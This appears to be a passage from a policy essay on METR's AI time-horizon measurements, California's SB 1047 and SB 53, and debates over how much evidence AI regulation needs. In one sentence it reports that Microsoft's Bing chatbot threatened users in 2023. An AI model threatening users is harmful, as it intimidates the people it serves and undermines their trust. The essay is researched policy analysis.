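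The 2026 edition was also out of date when it appeared. In December 2025, METR had added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, nearly twice the report's 2.5 hours. The report also repeated the seven-month doubling time, but METR had just revised its tests, and *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a forum post, gave the doubling time since 2023 as 131 days. Over two years, a horizon grows about 12-fold if it doubles every 207 days (about seven months) and about 48-fold if it doubles every 131 days.

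One sentence in the technical supplement seems inconsistent with METR's method. It puts success below 25 percent on four-hour tasks for models that succeed 50 percent of the time on 2.5-hour tasks. If the same model succeeds 80 percent of the time on 25-minute tasks, the slope β of METR's fitted curve is about 0.77, and the curve gives 41 percent at four hours. Success would not fall to 25 percent until tasks took about ten hours. The supplement's figure may come from raw results for one model, which can differ from the fitted curve. An aide with a calculator could still have noticed the mismatch and asked about it.

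By April 2026, people were drawing different conclusions from METR's chart of AI time horizons. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes optimists who took it as proof that human-level AI was close, safety advocates who saw a coming catastrophe, and chief executives who changed strategy because of it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that hosts the chart, responds to such readings, explaining that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can work alone for eight hours or that it can automate every job.

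### What researchers have measured since

METR soon ran short of hard tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks in its revised set take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Small corrections could also change the estimates substantially. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then found an error and lowered it to about 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Metavert adds that in October 2026 METR's page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 without time horizons.

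In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) question the time horizon as a unit of measurement. They reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they get longer for people, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The summary that officials read in February 2026 described a rise from under 10 minutes to half an hour. By this analysis, that was a smaller advance than it appeared, because almost all of it fell within the range where difficulty barely changes.

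This calls for care with projections, though it doesn't mean AI progress is slow. Between April 2025 and February 2026, the longest horizon on METR's chart rose from about 110 minutes to about 12 hours, well beyond the flat stretch. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends the trend until the horizon equals a skilled person's working week, month and year, and describes the resulting dates as an extrapolation, not a forecast of when AI will replace software products. Critics have a stronger case about what the tasks represent. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the tasks contrived and the sample of human testers small and biased. METR's own checks support part of this criticism. In 2025, METR gave an agent a few real software jobs, and the code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). The horizon also varies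 greatly by subject. For operating a computer through its screen, it was 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks, according to a 2025 METR analysis cited in *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026).

The influence of METR's paper can be traced easily to official reports, but not clearly to any binding rule. California's law and the EU's AI Act both set their main thresholds by the computing power a developer uses in training. A company knows that number before anyone tests the model, and it doesn't depend on whether a test set has enough hard tasks. If lawmakers had written a 20-hour time horizon into a statute in February 2026, the regulator could not have measured it three months later.

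### The California case

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes.

Credentials could not settle the argument over SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the same line of research. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. LeCun, then at Meta, opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who warned that it would hurt universities and small developers. Li had co-founded a start-up, World Labs, with money from Andreessen Horowitz, which campaigned against the bill. On the other side, the director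 of the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill, had co-founded a company that tests AI for safety. He gave up his stake after critics objected.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and called for rules "rooted in science and fact". He asked Fei-Fei Li, one of the bill's best-known opponents, to help prepare a report on what should replace it. Her co-authors were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

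Of the group's 23 named contributors, 14 came from Stanford, five from Berkeley and four from Carnegie. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie were the lead writers. The report lists only a Stanford affiliation for Li and for Percy Liang, a senior adviser who had co-founded the AI company Together.ai. The group asked outsiders to review its draft, and these included Bengio and the law professor Lawrence Lessig, who had both supported SB 1047.

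Bommasani, Singer and colleagues published the final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. They took no position on any bill and offered eight principles under the motto "trust but verify". They wrote that evidence of some dangers had grown since the veto, and even since their March draft. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out a similar danger. They drew much of their account of AI's abilities and risks from the first International AI Safety Report, which is a clear case of Cao and colleagues' indirect pathway.

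On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

| Measure | SB 1047 (vetoed) | The June 2025 report | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety plans | Required | Recommended more transparency | Required of the largest developers |
| Reporting serious incidents | Required | Recommended | Required, for a short list of grave events |
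| Protecting whistleblowers | Required | Recommended | Required, for certain staff |
| Outside checks | Yearly audits | Recommended, with legal protection for testers | Developers only describe any outside testing |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not among the eight principles | Not required |
| Duty to take reasonable care | Required | Not among the eight principles | Not required, though developers can be fined for breaking the law's other rules |
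| Threshold | Computing power and cost | Fit the goal, and change as AI changes | Computing power, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue and a yearly review |

The final version of SB 53 kept provisions for transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but mostly left out the independent checking that the "verify" in "trust but verify" depends on. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

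The dates suggest that the report had some effect. When Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, it covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, weeks after the report came out, he added the duties to publish plans and report incidents. But his vetoed bill, SB 1047, had already contained versions of both, and legislators in New York and Illinois were considering similar measures. The group probably mattered mainly because it gave the governor a reason to accept some ideas he had turned down.

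### How much evidence is enough

The fight over SB 1047 was partly about the burden of proof. Members of Congress who opposed the bill wrote that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Around the same time, 17 researchers, including Bommasani, Li and Liang, published an essay calling for "science- and evidence-based AI policy". They wanted any policy that is hard to reverse to meet a high standard of evidence.

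Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that the available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers study easily measured harms first, and nobody can observe a disaster that has not happened yet. The companies facing regulation also pay for much of the research. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades responding to proposed regulation by asking for more proof.

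They also found that five of the essay's 17 authors had ties to AI or data companies that the essay did not mention. The authors later added a note saying that some of them had unlisted affiliations, without naming any. The criticism of the disclosure is fair, but it does not refute the argument about evidence.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, such as a ban on releasing an AI system, from process rules, such as a requirement to register a model or report accidents. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do with a system, while process rules govern how the developer goes about it. They argue that uncertainty can be a reason to postpone a ban, but is a reason to adopt reporting rules at once, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine fully in place and the United States had one, a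 government AI safety institute.

The standard of proof for a rule should depend on its cost and the harm it would prevent. Suppose a rule costs *C* and would prevent harm worth *H* if the danger is real. The rule is worthwhile when the probability of the danger is greater than *C* ÷ *H*. If the total harm is 100 units, a reporting rule that costs 1 unit and prevents a tenth of the harm is worthwhile above a probability of 10 percent. A ban that costs 40 units and prevents all of the harm is worthwhile only above 40 percent. Counting the value of what officials learn from the reports would lower the reporting rule's threshold further.

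Their historical cases are weaker support. Tobacco, acid rain, ozone depletion and climate change all proved to be real dangers, so delay was bound to look foolish. A fair test would include false alarms and the rules people adopted because of them. Their claim that extra paperwork is a "practically negligible" burden is a judgement about large developers, and a university laboratory might see it differently.

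The two sides have since moved closer. Bommasani and Singer's California report accepts modelling and historical comparison as evidence, as well as observed harm, noting that people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without seeing one explode. It also recommends rules that generate evidence. Weeks later, Bommasani and 19 co-authors, including all three leaders of the California group, published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* in *Science*, which argues that policy should draw on scientific evidence and help produce it. Casper and colleagues had thanked Bommasani for discussions, and he and Casper both worked on the International AI Safety Report 2026. They still differ over how much proof a government needs before it restricts what a developer may do.

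Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for officials' choice between acting early, which may lock in rules that don't work, and waiting, which may leave people unprotected. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published by the UN in July 2026, adds that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Bengio also co-chairs that panel, so the two statements are less independent than they look. Neither statement resolves what officials should do, and a lobbyist for delay and a campaigner for a ban can each quote the half that supports their position.

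One option is to agree now on a rule that takes effect only if a test produces a particular result, as in the companies' safety policies. The METR case shows how this can fail. The test has to remain reliable at the level where the rule would apply, and someone has to fund harder tests before the existing ones become too easy.

### Which research gets through

Nobody has measured which AI safety papers influence policy. Some patterns come from studies of research in general, and others are inferences from a few cases.

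| Pattern | Basis |
|---|---|
| Reviews get into policy documents more often than single studies | Measured, across all fields |
| Computer science gets in less often than social science | Measured, for papers up to 2019 |
| A small, connected group supplies much of what international bodies cite | Measured, across many fields |
| Findings with a simple number travel furthest | Inferred, mainly from METR |
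| Measures that someone has already drafted or tried get adopted first | Inferred, mainly from California |
| Theory, unaffiliated authors and slow or negative results lose out | Inferred, with some evidence against |

METR's chart had one line, a familiar unit and a doubling time that fits in a sentence. A mathematical paper on the conditions under which an AI system would let people switch it off may matter more in the long run, but it has no figure to quote and no test for an institute to run. An aide searching for evidence will find the chart first, and if officials then fund what they have heard of, researchers will have a reason to produce more charts.

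California's legislators adopted measures that companies already practised or that had precedents in other industries, such as incident reporting. Those measures were easier to write into law and easier for developers to accept than an untested safeguard would have been, however good it was.

Unaffiliated researchers are probably at a disadvantage because the people who draft official reports come from a few institutions and know each other's work. The Swiss politicians in Hanimann's experiment also gave a lot of weight to experts' employers, though the questions were about health. METR is a partial exception, since it was only a few years old when its chart spread. But its staff had already tested models for leading developers, so officials and journalists had a reason to take its work seriously before they read the paper.

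Negative results are a less clear case. In a 2025 randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Reuters and many other outlets covered the trial, which suggests that a disappointing result can get wide attention if it is surprising and comes with a number. The follow-up was harder to report. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), newer tools seemed to speed programmers up, but the trial could no longer measure by how much, partly because some programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Officials who remember the 19 percent figure may not have heard about the follow-up, and so may not realise that the figure describes early 2025.

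An aide can make up for some of this by asking direct questions. They can ask a government testing institute which of its tests found nothing, and a synthesis report's writers which papers they read but left out. For theory, the aide can ask two specialists who disagree which result they would both want a legislator to know. For any famous number, the aide can ask the researchers who produced it when the latest measurement was made, which they can usually answer in one email.
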